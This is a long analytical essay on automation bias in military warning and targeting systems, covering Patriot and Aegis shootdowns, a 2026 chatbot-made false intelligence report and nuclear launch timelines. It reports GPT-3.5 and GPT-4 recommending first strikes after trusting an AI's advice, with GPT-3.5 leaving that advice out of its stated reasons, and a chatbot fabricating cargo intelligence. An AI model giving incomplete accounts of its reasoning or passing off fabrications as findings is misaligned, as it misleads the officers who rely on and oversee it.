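Only one of these experiments asked people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, summarised an undergraduate thesis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. It has not gone through peer review, and its 113 participants were mostly people without relevant expertise. (The use of AI to strengthen nuclear threats is a separate subject, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, discuss.)

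Participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators (at most about four seconds per indicator), estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data and used only those indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

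In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested a low risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in all four earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had badly overestimated the risk in one earlier crisis | 9.1% |

The percentages match 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44. With groups this small, the effect of the reliable AI could be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The reliable AI probably made people more willing to launch, but "three times as likely" is not a reliable estimate for a real crisis.

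The result also depends on the figure Tao chose for the AI. Across the scenarios, people tended to launch once they put the chance of a North Korean attack above about 61%. Anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67% would have been just over that threshold. If the AI's estimate had been 55%, people might have trusted it just as much and launched far less often. Leaders shown a probability on a screen may be similarly sensitive to a small change in it, even when nobody knows how the program calculated it.

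The launches in this experiment were also first strikes. No sensor had detected a missile. The AI was predicting what an enemy would do, and a president can't check a prediction by calling a radar site.

Tao also found that a single visible failure removed the effect, and recommends showing operators such failures in training. The idea is promising and easy to try. But the AI failed in the same way in the earlier crisis and in the test, by reporting a high risk when the indicators were low. Participants may have learned to recognise that particular error, or they may have started ignoring the AI altogether. The summary reports no test of whether they would still have accepted a correct warning that the indicators didn't make obvious.

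A second experiment put the same crises to two language models, ten times per group. With no AI advice, neither chose to launch in the fifth crisis. After four reliable assessments, GPT-3.5 chose to launch in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. Both models are long out of date, so the rates mean little now. But in explaining five of its nine launch decisions, GPT-3.5 cited the warning data and left out the AI's assessment. If a military used one program to review another's output, the second could repeat the first's error, and an officer could mistake this for independent confirmation.

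### From one person at a screen to a warning centre

There is very little evidence about the people who would do these jobs. Paul Lushenko surveyed US cadets and military personnel about their attitudes to AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, some respondents trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it. That is reassuring only if attitudes predict behaviour under pressure. In Skitka's flight experiment, students underestimated how reliable their automated aid was but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

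Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were students. They suggest repeating it with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and later-career officers, who might be more or less prone to the bias.

Warning officers would probably do better at the routine parts of their job than members of the public who could barely tell one aircraft from another. But nobody has experience of recognising the start of a nuclear war. Holbrook's participants deferred when they were unsure what they had seen, and an expert trying to judge whether a nuclear war had started may be just as unsure.

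Except for the cadets who worked with a robot for three months, the participants used their machines for only one session, while an officer may use the same system for years. If it has always worked well, he will resemble the participants who saw only successes from Tao's AI, but he will have seen far more of them. A president who first sees the system's output during a crisis might know nothing about its past errors.

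Tao gives reasons to expect less or more deference in a real crisis. Leaders might think harder when millions of lives are at stake, and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under greater stress, and a real system might combine thousands of indicators that nobody could read in time. No survey can reproduce those stakes, so the experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

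Teams might catch errors that individuals miss, depending on what each member can see. If one officer accepts a wrong assessment 8.3% of the time, two officers whose errors are independent would both accept it about 0.7% of the time. If they always make the same errors, because they look at the same display and reason in the same way, the figure stays at 8.3%. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone. Some of the command posts of 1980 had a better arrangement, because they received sensor data by separate routes and could compare it over the telephone. Participants in these experiments could not ask for another sensor reading.

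Real warning centres also have procedures, such as the one that started the bombers' engines in June 1980, and these can matter more than anyone's trust in the machine. Kahn and colleagues similarly note that standing orders can tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The organisation would then be responsible for the resulting errors, even if no operator had automation bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could tell some teams to act on every machine warning and others to check a sensor first, then compare how often each group acted on false warnings.

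## Military errors in which a machine's output was followed or misread

By 2003 the US Army was training soldiers who operated Patriot to act on the machine's warnings. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those it classes as threats. During the invasion of Iraq that spring, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

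### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried its transponder using the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

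The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. Several had little to do with the crew's judgement:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq had.
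- The Tornado's transponder was faulty, probably because of a power failure that gave its crew no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only through another battery's radio, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

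The inquiry also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

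The crew made a commission error, although they checked the warning before firing. Their check could not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, because neither replies. As an invented example, if one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to answer and 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every enemy missile, silence raises the odds of a missile 50-fold, but the odds are still 20 to 1 that the object is friendly. The missing Mode 1 codes may have made little difference, because there is no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any IFF signal during its mission, and a transponder without power could not have answered in any mode.

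The battery's crew decided to fire. Accounts that call the battery "autonomous", such as FlightGlobal's reference to its "autonomous mode", can mislead readers about this. In the British inquiry, the word means that the battery was working without its usual links to headquarters.

US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. Its investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted those rules among the causes. The British conclusion seems more useful, because another crew following the same rules could have made the same mistake.

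Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) mentions his death alongside the Tornado case. The system had reported a ballistic missile, and accounts differ on what happened next. The title of the entry in the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving automated systems, describes a misclassified aircraft and a death "upon approval to fire". Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes a false missile track, possibly caused by interference between radars, and a launch nobody had ordered. In his account, officers at headquarters saw the track and told the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers left standby.

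If Scharre is right, the officers believed a false warning but meant only to prepare. The point of no return came when the crew readied the launchers, earlier than they realised.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It also found that IFF performed poorly and that Patriot was weakly linked to other air defences, and it recommended more control by operators. Part of the problem was the amount of friendly traffic. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with up to 60 Patriot units, which by the Board's estimate created millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If each of two million opportunities carried a one-in-a-million chance of a mistaken launch, the expected number of mistaken launches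 would be two.

CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. It published *Patriot Wars* by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades. Hawley (2017) argued that automation had turned crews into supervisors of a machine while the Army still trained them mainly through routine drills.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

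On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines long-range radar with computers and displays, and the crew would have done better to pay more attention to it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after the admiral who led it, found that the Aegis sensor data were accurate. It does not support the common claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew ignored it. Aegis supplied the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and transponder code, and people had to work out what the aircraft was. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of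 the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

| | What the ship's data showed | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, reaching 13,500 feet at impact | Descending rapidly towards the ship |
| Transponder | Mode III only, code 6760 | A Mode II code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
| Route | Inside its assigned air corridor | Leaving its route for an attack position |

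The F-14 report began with a separate device for reading transponders. Its operator had to move the area it covered by hand, and he had apparently left it on Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. After the airliner moved away, the device probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator then announced that the airliner was an F-14.

Someone did check for a scheduled flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor look at the timetable, and the sailor found no flight. The room was dark, the airports were in different time zones, and Flight 655 was late. (Crowe put the delay at 27 minutes.)

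Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on one of the large displays, at least three minutes before the captain fired. The system had already listed the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy", because standing orders applied that label to every aircraft coming from Iran. The "F-14" label was an operator's error, but anyone glancing at the displays could have mistaken both labels for sensor data.

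In the last minute before the ship fired, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, although his own console would have shown it climbing. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought stress might have led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject information that doesn't fit what they already believe. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed on the reports without looking at the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

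The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting a gun battle with Iranian small boats at the time. He relied on spoken reports about the aircraft, and the large screen he was watching could not display altitude in real time.

Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives a different explanation for the altitude reports. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship had given it. According to this account, the computer gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he got correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. The Fogarty report confirms the change of number. If the rest is true, the system's design was partly to blame, but the air-defence adviser could still have found the right altitude on his console.

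Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crowe thought they probably didn't settle the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and this one was heading for the ship and ignoring radio warnings. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

Crist has the better argument. Rogers already had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he held off because he had detected no electronic emissions to confirm that it was a fighter. He might have waited again if he had known it was climbing. Crowe also dismissed each piece of reassuring evidence separately, noting that an attacker could use a civilian code or fly in an air corridor, but the evidence is stronger when combined. As an illustration, if a steady climb, a civilian code and a position in the corridor were each three times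 as likely for an airliner as for an attacker, and were independent, together they would favour an airliner by 27 to 1. That evidence would still have had to outweigh the intelligence warnings of an Iranian attack that weekend, and Rogers had less than a minute for his final decision.

The Vincennes crew believed what their colleagues told them and did not look at the Aegis data. This was not algorithm aversion in the usual sense, because nobody had decided that the data were unreliable. A general warning to distrust computers might have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the Vincennes crew another reason to ignore the console. In both cases the label on the display was wrong, while the basic measurements seem to have been right. Advice to check an aircraft's height, speed and course before accepting its label would have suited both crews better, if they had time to follow it.

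### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. According to Task & Purpose, the ship mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile destroyed it. Another missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

The ship's IFF had been failing for weeks, as had Link 16, a network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. Investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, along with distractions among the watch crew. People on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and a person or a system had tagged the two jets as unknown. They were relying on the absence of reports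 of friendly aircraft, but a failed network does not send those reports.

The investigation also describes how slowly people reacted once the mistake began to emerge. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a much faster order might have come too late. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third friendly jet but never fired at it, so that jet survived despite the late order.

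Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025). Crowe had defended Rogers's decision as the only prudent one, given what Rogers believed. Both captains had a false picture of the air around them, so the two judgments differ partly over whether the captain should have questioned that picture.

More friendly-fire losses occurred during the 2026 war with Iran, but investigators had published no findings on their causes by early December. In March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes Central Command's statement that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research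 Service also lists them as friendly-fire losses.

Those official accounts do not establish what fired. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a general consensus that it was a Patriot battery, but notes that the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also attributes the shootdown to a Kuwaiti fighter. If that's right, the case is not another Patriot failure, and the Kuwaiti pilot could have misread a display, received bad information from a controller or misidentified the jets by sight.

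A US F-16 went down near Iran on 4 December, and another American fighter is believed to have hit it (Gordon, 2026, *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*). The incident is not evidence for or against automation bias until investigators explain what the pilots saw and heard.

### A chatbot's error in a standard intelligence report

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and came from a chatbot, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026). The military was preparing to board the ship when officials discovered the error.

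Several outlets retold CNN's account. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* traces the error through these steps:

1. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and misidentified the cargo.
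3. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.
4. The analyst sent out the report, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

The third step made the error much harder to notice. Officers reading a standard report would normally assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence and could defend the conclusion. This report may also have seemed to rest on two independent kinds of source, public information and intercepted signals, although a single program had interpreted both. Rewriting the answer with AI probably made it look more finished but added no evidence.

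If there was any automation bias, it was probably the analyst's. The officers planning the operation may have thought they were relying on a person. If so, a general warning about chatbots would not have helped them, because they would have needed to know that a chatbot had produced the central claim. Shanahan had worried that leaders might not realise AI had shaped the assessments they received, and that seems to have happened here.

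The operation stopped because officials went back to the original intelligence. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* reports that they did so shortly before the planned boarding, with aircraft already in the air. American officers made a similar check sooner in the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, within minutes of the first warning. Nobody has said publicly why officials checked the intelligence when they did. If rules required a review before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the outcome depended much more on luck.

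The account rests on unnamed sources, four of whom described the preparations. Two of those four said aircraft were airborne and armed personnel were getting ready to board. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, commented. It is unclear what the ship was carrying, whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and whether the analyst knew that its answer was doubtful.

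Some retellings overstate the evidence. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says the US Army responded to a report of nuclear arms on board, but the intelligence report was about components of a weapons programme. The claim that the error "almost started a war" is a source's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have caused a serious dispute, but a war would have required further decisions in Beijing and Washington.

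Still, similar errors seem likely, because rare errors can add up quickly when many people use AI tools. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI service, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one prompt in ten million led to a false report that set forces in motion, there would already have been several such reports. That rate is invented, and the analyst may have used another service. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no common way to check the results.

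### Target lists in Iran and Gaza

People also blame AI for civilian deaths in recent bombing campaigns. AI output may have contributed, but outdated information and commanders' policies could explain much of the harm without automation bias.

During the 2026 Iran war, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying that one of its targets, apparently this one, was a school. An officer working from an old target file could have made the same mistake without AI. The mistake would be automation bias if officers could have found the note but didn't look because the software had already selected the target.

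How much AI contributed therefore depends on how the school got onto the list and what the officers who approved it could see. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A shortage of trained people would make checks less likely whatever software the military used.

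In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published a report by Yuval Abraham on Lavender, an Israeli military system. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000. They said the army had checked a sample and found the system about 90% accurate, and that officers then spent around 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

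The Israeli military disputed the sources' account of what Lavender did and how carefully people checked it. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate and the error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But the army knew about the errors and had decided to accept them. The same account also describes a policy of commanders allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, which would have killed civilians even if every name had been correct.

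One way to separate automation bias from policy is to ask whether the officers would have acted differently if they had known how reliable the machine was. Officers who assumed that a name on the list was almost certainly right might have. But an officer who knew that one name in ten was wrong, and had orders to approve strikes after a brief check, might have approved the same strikes without overestimating the machine.

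## Where a nuclear launch can still be stopped

If Russia fired its land-based missiles at the United States, the president would have roughly six to ten minutes to decide whether to launch American missiles from their silos before the warheads arrived. The missiles would start to leave within about five minutes of a decision to launch, and nobody could recall them. Bombers can turn back hours later, but the United States no longer keeps them ready to take off at short notice.

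### The time budget

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, sets out a timeline for a US launch on warning.

| Step | Minutes after the Russian launch |
|---|---|
| A satellite detects the rocket motors | 1 |
| Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | 4 |
| Staff get the president and any reachable advisers on a call | 4–9 |
| The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options | 9–10 |
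| Ground radars detect the missiles | 10–15 |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 |
| The president gives an order and proves his identity | 17–17.5 |
| The Pentagon writes and sends the order | 18–20 |
| Missile crews check the order and send launch signals | 20–22 |
| American missiles leave their silos | 22–27 |
| The first Russian warheads land | 27–30 |

In this version the president gets seven minutes. Launching all the silo-based missiles takes five minutes. If the first warheads landed at minute 30, the launch could therefore start as late as minute 25, and the president would have ten minutes. That fits the "at most 10 minutes" that Blair gave The Japan Times (2017), although he said roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts expect less than ten.

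Marsh's estimate of 17 to 21 minutes apparently allowed no time for getting people on the phone (five minutes in Blair's timeline), briefing the president (one) or emptying the silos (five). Subtracting those eleven minutes leaves 6 to 10 minutes, so the estimates differ mostly because of the steps they leave out.

Better technology could save only some of this time. Assembling a conference call takes five of the first ten minutes, and a faster system might shorten that. But radars cannot detect the missiles until they rise above the horizon, so in Blair's timeline the president starts deliberating before the radars, the second type of sensor, have reported. At Congress's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, studied how to give presidents more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden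 and colleagues, 2019), the resulting report, concluded that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes in a large attack, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit.

A missile from a submarine near the US coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Blair's timeline, ten minutes pass before the president starts to deliberate and another five between the order and the first American launch, which leaves none of the 15 for deliberation. Chambers and colleagues consider a strike on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time. Blair also says that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines would probably escape detection for their whole flight, leaving no warning to act on.

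India and Pakistan have less time still. A rough formula for the flight time of a ballistic missile launched at 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, is:

flight time = √(2 × distance ÷ *g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Delhi and Islamabad are about 690 kilometres apart, which gives just over six minutes. A missile with 300 kilometres to travel would need about four. The time for the motor to burn adds a little to both figures. Even so, the missile would land before an American president, on Blair's timeline, had heard what the options were.

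### From the president's order to the launch crews

A launch is easiest to stop before the president orders it. Officers who decide that a warning is false can end the conference, and a president can wait for more information or choose not to respond. But no adviser can veto a launch. The Congressional Research Service quotes General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. A launch on warning would leave hardly any time to consult or change the order.

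The president gives the order over a line to the Pentagon's war room and reads out codes from a card. The codes confirm the president's identity but not that the attack is real. The war room then takes between half a minute and two and a half minutes to write and send the order. A president who changed their mind during that time could presumably say so on the same line, although neither Blair nor the Congressional Research Service describes a procedure for it.

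The order is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the war plan to carry out, the time of launch, codes to unlock the weapons, and codes to prove that the message is genuine. The war room sends it directly to the submarine, bomber and missile crews and, at the same time, to everyone else in the chain of command, so no general can stop the order by refusing to pass it on.

In each underground launch control centre, two officers check the message against codes they already hold. They then take keys from separate lock-boxes and turn them together, according to Warrior Maven. Published accounts of the Minuteman, the only US land-based nuclear missile, say that five centres share control of a squadron's missiles. Keys turned in one centre count as a single vote, and a prompt launch normally requires votes from two centres. Crews in the other centres can block a launch they believe is unauthorised.

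These arrangements protect well against a rogue officer or a forged order, but they do little to stop a mistaken order. If a president believes a false alarm and orders a launch, the order is genuine and every code will match. The crews don't assess the satellite or radar data and have no reason to hesitate. Adding crews would not help, because they would all be checking the same valid message.

A Congressional Research Service primer quotes Blair as saying that nobody can reverse a launch order once it has gone out. The nuclear-policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis writes in a timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) that new presidents learn this at their first nuclear briefing. Shanahan notes that official doctrine nonetheless lists the "termination" of nuclear strikes among the functions of command. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which ChinaTalk quotes, also promises a human in the loop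 for decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

Both can be right if termination means holding back weapons that have not yet been launched. A second order could in principle reach the forces holding them, but it would be almost useless for the Minuteman crews, who need only about two minutes to act on the first. If the president had set a later launch time, there would be more chance to change course.

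### Missiles that cannot turn back and bombers that can

The three kinds of US nuclear force would carry out the same order at very different times. If the warning was false, the error would be obvious by minute 30, because no warheads would have landed.

| Force | When it fires, in Blair's timeline | Time to cancel after the error is obvious |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | From minute 22 | None |
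| Submarine missiles | From minute 35–40 | 5–10 minutes |
| Bombers | After 8–12 hours | More than 7 hours |

The land-based missiles would hit Russia between minutes 50 and 60. For at least 20 minutes, the president would know that the attack had never happened and that American warheads were about to land. He could telephone Moscow but could not stop the warheads.

Submarines would fire after the mistake had been discovered, so they are less dangerous in a false alarm than their missiles' short flight times suggest. This depends on a cancelling message reaching a crew that is busy preparing to launch, which Blair evidently did not count on. NTI's figure of 12 minutes for a submarine to launch would also leave less time to cancel than Blair's figure.

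Bombers are the easiest to stop because the Air Force planned for them to turn back unless they were ordered to attack. Under this rule, called positive control, Strategic Air Command could send bombers towards the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but the crews could not fly past a point well short of their targets without a coded order. A crew whose radio failed before the order arrived would turn back, but if the radio failed afterwards, the crew would keep going because a recall message could not reach them.

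The United States took its bombers off alert in 1991, and Chambers and colleagues confirm that the bombers now need time to prepare. On an ordinary day, only missiles are ready to fire within minutes.

Missiles could in theory carry a device that lets their owner destroy them in flight. The US military fits one to test missiles so that a safety officer can blow up any that veer off course, but leaves it out of missiles on alert. The usual reason is that an enemy who obtained the code, or found a way to imitate the signal, could destroy an entire retaliatory strike. Even the suspicion that an enemy had this ability might weaken deterrence. The device could also go off by accident or fail when needed.

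Destroying a missile by remote command after launch is also difficult in practice. Its motors burn for only a few minutes, and then it releases its warheads, which coast for most of the journey. Blowing up the rocket after that would not stop the warheads, so each one would need its own receiver and explosive, and the signal would have to reach it thousands of miles away. Some critics have still proposed destruct commands, pointing out that the military already trusts codes to prevent unauthorised launches.

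### Why people may fail to stop in time

Officers pass on alarms routinely but need authority and evidence to cancel one. Warning teams must report their level of confidence about three minutes after the first detection. If the defense secretary, who is NORAD's superior, can't be reached, the Pentagon can go straight to the president. Strategic Command can start the emergency conference before the Pentagon does, or its commander might call the president's mobile phone. Blair describes all of these routes, which exist because a real attack might kill or cut off some of the people in the chain.

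An officer who wants to withdraw an alarm has a harder job, because he has to be sure that no missile is coming, and being wrong would be unforgivable. In June 1980, NORAD judged the data false about 15 minutes before it formally answered that there was no attack.

The advisers best placed to urge delay may also be absent or silent. According to Blair, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency conference in time, in both exercises and real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Chambers and colleagues, who interviewed 33 current and former officials and other experts, found that most of the people likely to take part had barely practised. They also describe improvements. The scripts for these calls have become more conversational and less like an interrogation, and training focuses less on a massive attack.

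Chambers and colleagues argue that the president can go back and forth between asking what is happening and asking what to do about it, and that a launch is only one possible result. They object to the common picture of the process as a conveyor belt that ends in a launch. Their account fairly describes how the system should work, but it is more convincing for a crisis that lasts hours than for Blair's seven minutes, which allow time for perhaps two or three questions.

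Preparations can also become harder to stop once the other side notices them. Chambers and colleagues want the United States to watch more closely for early signs of an attack, such as movements of enemy nuclear forces and intercepted orders. They also suggest practising ways to make American forces harder to destroy, which in a crisis can mean sending submarines to sea and moving bombers. A Russian analyst with the same instructions could read those movements as early signs of an American attack. If Russia then alerted its own forces, American officers who had begun to doubt the original alarm might take the Russian alert as confirmation.

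The fear of losing weapons on the ground makes waiting feel dangerous. Chambers and colleagues call this pressure "employ before destruction". It is strongest for silo missiles, because submarines can evade a threat and bombers can fly away, but silos cannot move. How much the fear should matter depends on what would survive an attack. By the rule used earlier for setting alarm thresholds, a president who thought a mistaken nuclear war 1,000 times worse than losing the silo missiles would need to be more than 99.9% sure of an attack before launching. But a president who feared that waiting meant losing the country's whole ability to respond might think the two outcomes equally bad, and launch when only slightly more than 50% sure.

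A president's fear of losing the ability to order a launch can be enough to cause one, even if the fear is mistaken. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair called US command links acutely vulnerable, along with the silos and the bombers in peacetime. Chambers and colleagues judge the forces as a whole highly survivable, but they also want stronger command links, so that no president feels he must give an order while he still can.

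A cancellation works only if it reaches the crews, they confirm it is genuine, and they follow it instead of the launch order they already have. If each of these steps had a 90% chance of happening in time, the cancellation would work about 73% of the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the US nuclear command network has 250 separate systems. Several routes help a cancellation get through, but officers also have to make sure that an old launch order isn't still travelling along one of them.

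Crews also have good reason to distrust a cancellation. An enemy who had just attacked would want to send a fake order to stand down, so crews must reject any cancellation that lacks valid codes, including a real one garbled in transmission. Blair mentions an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly resent a practice launch order as a real one. He does not say how far it went or who caught it. A crew would then have had to decide which of two official messages was the mistake.

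### India's accidental missile launch, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. The case is useful because both countries have nuclear weapons, and India knew it had made a mistake and had a telephone line to Pakistan.

Pakistan's air force first detected the missile at 18:43 local time, 104 kilometres inside India, according to a military briefing reported by Dawn (2022). It was flying at 40,000 feet and more than two and a half times the speed of sound. It headed south-west for 70 or 80 kilometres, then turned north-west, crossed the border, and fell near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50. At the reported speed, the first leg would have taken a little under two minutes, so Pakistan had about five minutes between the turn and the impact.

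(The published figures do not fit together perfectly. Dawn has the missile covering 124 kilometres of Pakistani territory in 224 seconds, while VOA gives about 204. At its reported top speed of Mach 3, it would have needed only about 140 seconds to cover that distance in a straight line.)

During those minutes Pakistani officers knew the object's position, speed and course, but they could not tell from radar whether it carried a warhead or whether anyone had meant to fire it. Pakistan did not shoot it down. TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan* describes the BrahMos as nuclear-capable, but India is thought to keep its nuclear warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, and a single missile would have been an unlikely way to start a war.

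India's air force knew that it had not intended a launch. Its officers moved to shut down the missile systems so that no more could fire, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). But Pakistan could not learn from the shutdown that the launch was an accident, and the same sources said that India did not use the hotline between the two armies' top commanders. The two countries' agreement to give notice of ballistic missile tests does not cover cruise missiles, so Pakistan also had no list of planned flights to check.

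Pakistan waited for an explanation before announcing the incident on 10 March. India issued its first statement the next day. By The Wire's count, it was 75 words long, and it did not name the missile or say where it had come from.

Bloomberg's sources also said that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India, then held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. No official has confirmed this. If it is true, the preparations probably continued after the impact, since five minutes is very little time to identify a missile, choose a target and ready a launcher. By then Pakistani officers could see that the missile had not exploded and that no others had followed. Someone who had to respond before it landed would not have had this evidence.

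Christopher Clary, a South Asia specialist, told Bloomberg that Pakistan would have had a few minutes or even a few seconds to coordinate a response, and that its radars may not have seen the missile. Pakistan may not have had time to decide anything during the flight, so it would be wrong to credit it with choosing then not to retaliate. Its restraint in the following hours is better evidence of good judgement.

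India's silence is harder to excuse. A call in the first few minutes could have told Pakistan what it most needed to know, that the launch was an accident. Officers at the base may not have known where the missile was heading. The defence minister told parliament that India learned "later" that it had landed in Pakistan, according to Rediff (2022). The officers might also have lacked authority to contact a foreign military, and their superiors may have wanted to know what had happened before admitting to it. None of this would explain a two-day delay. Even so, Pakistan might not have believed a call, because an attacker would also claim that the first missile was an accident.

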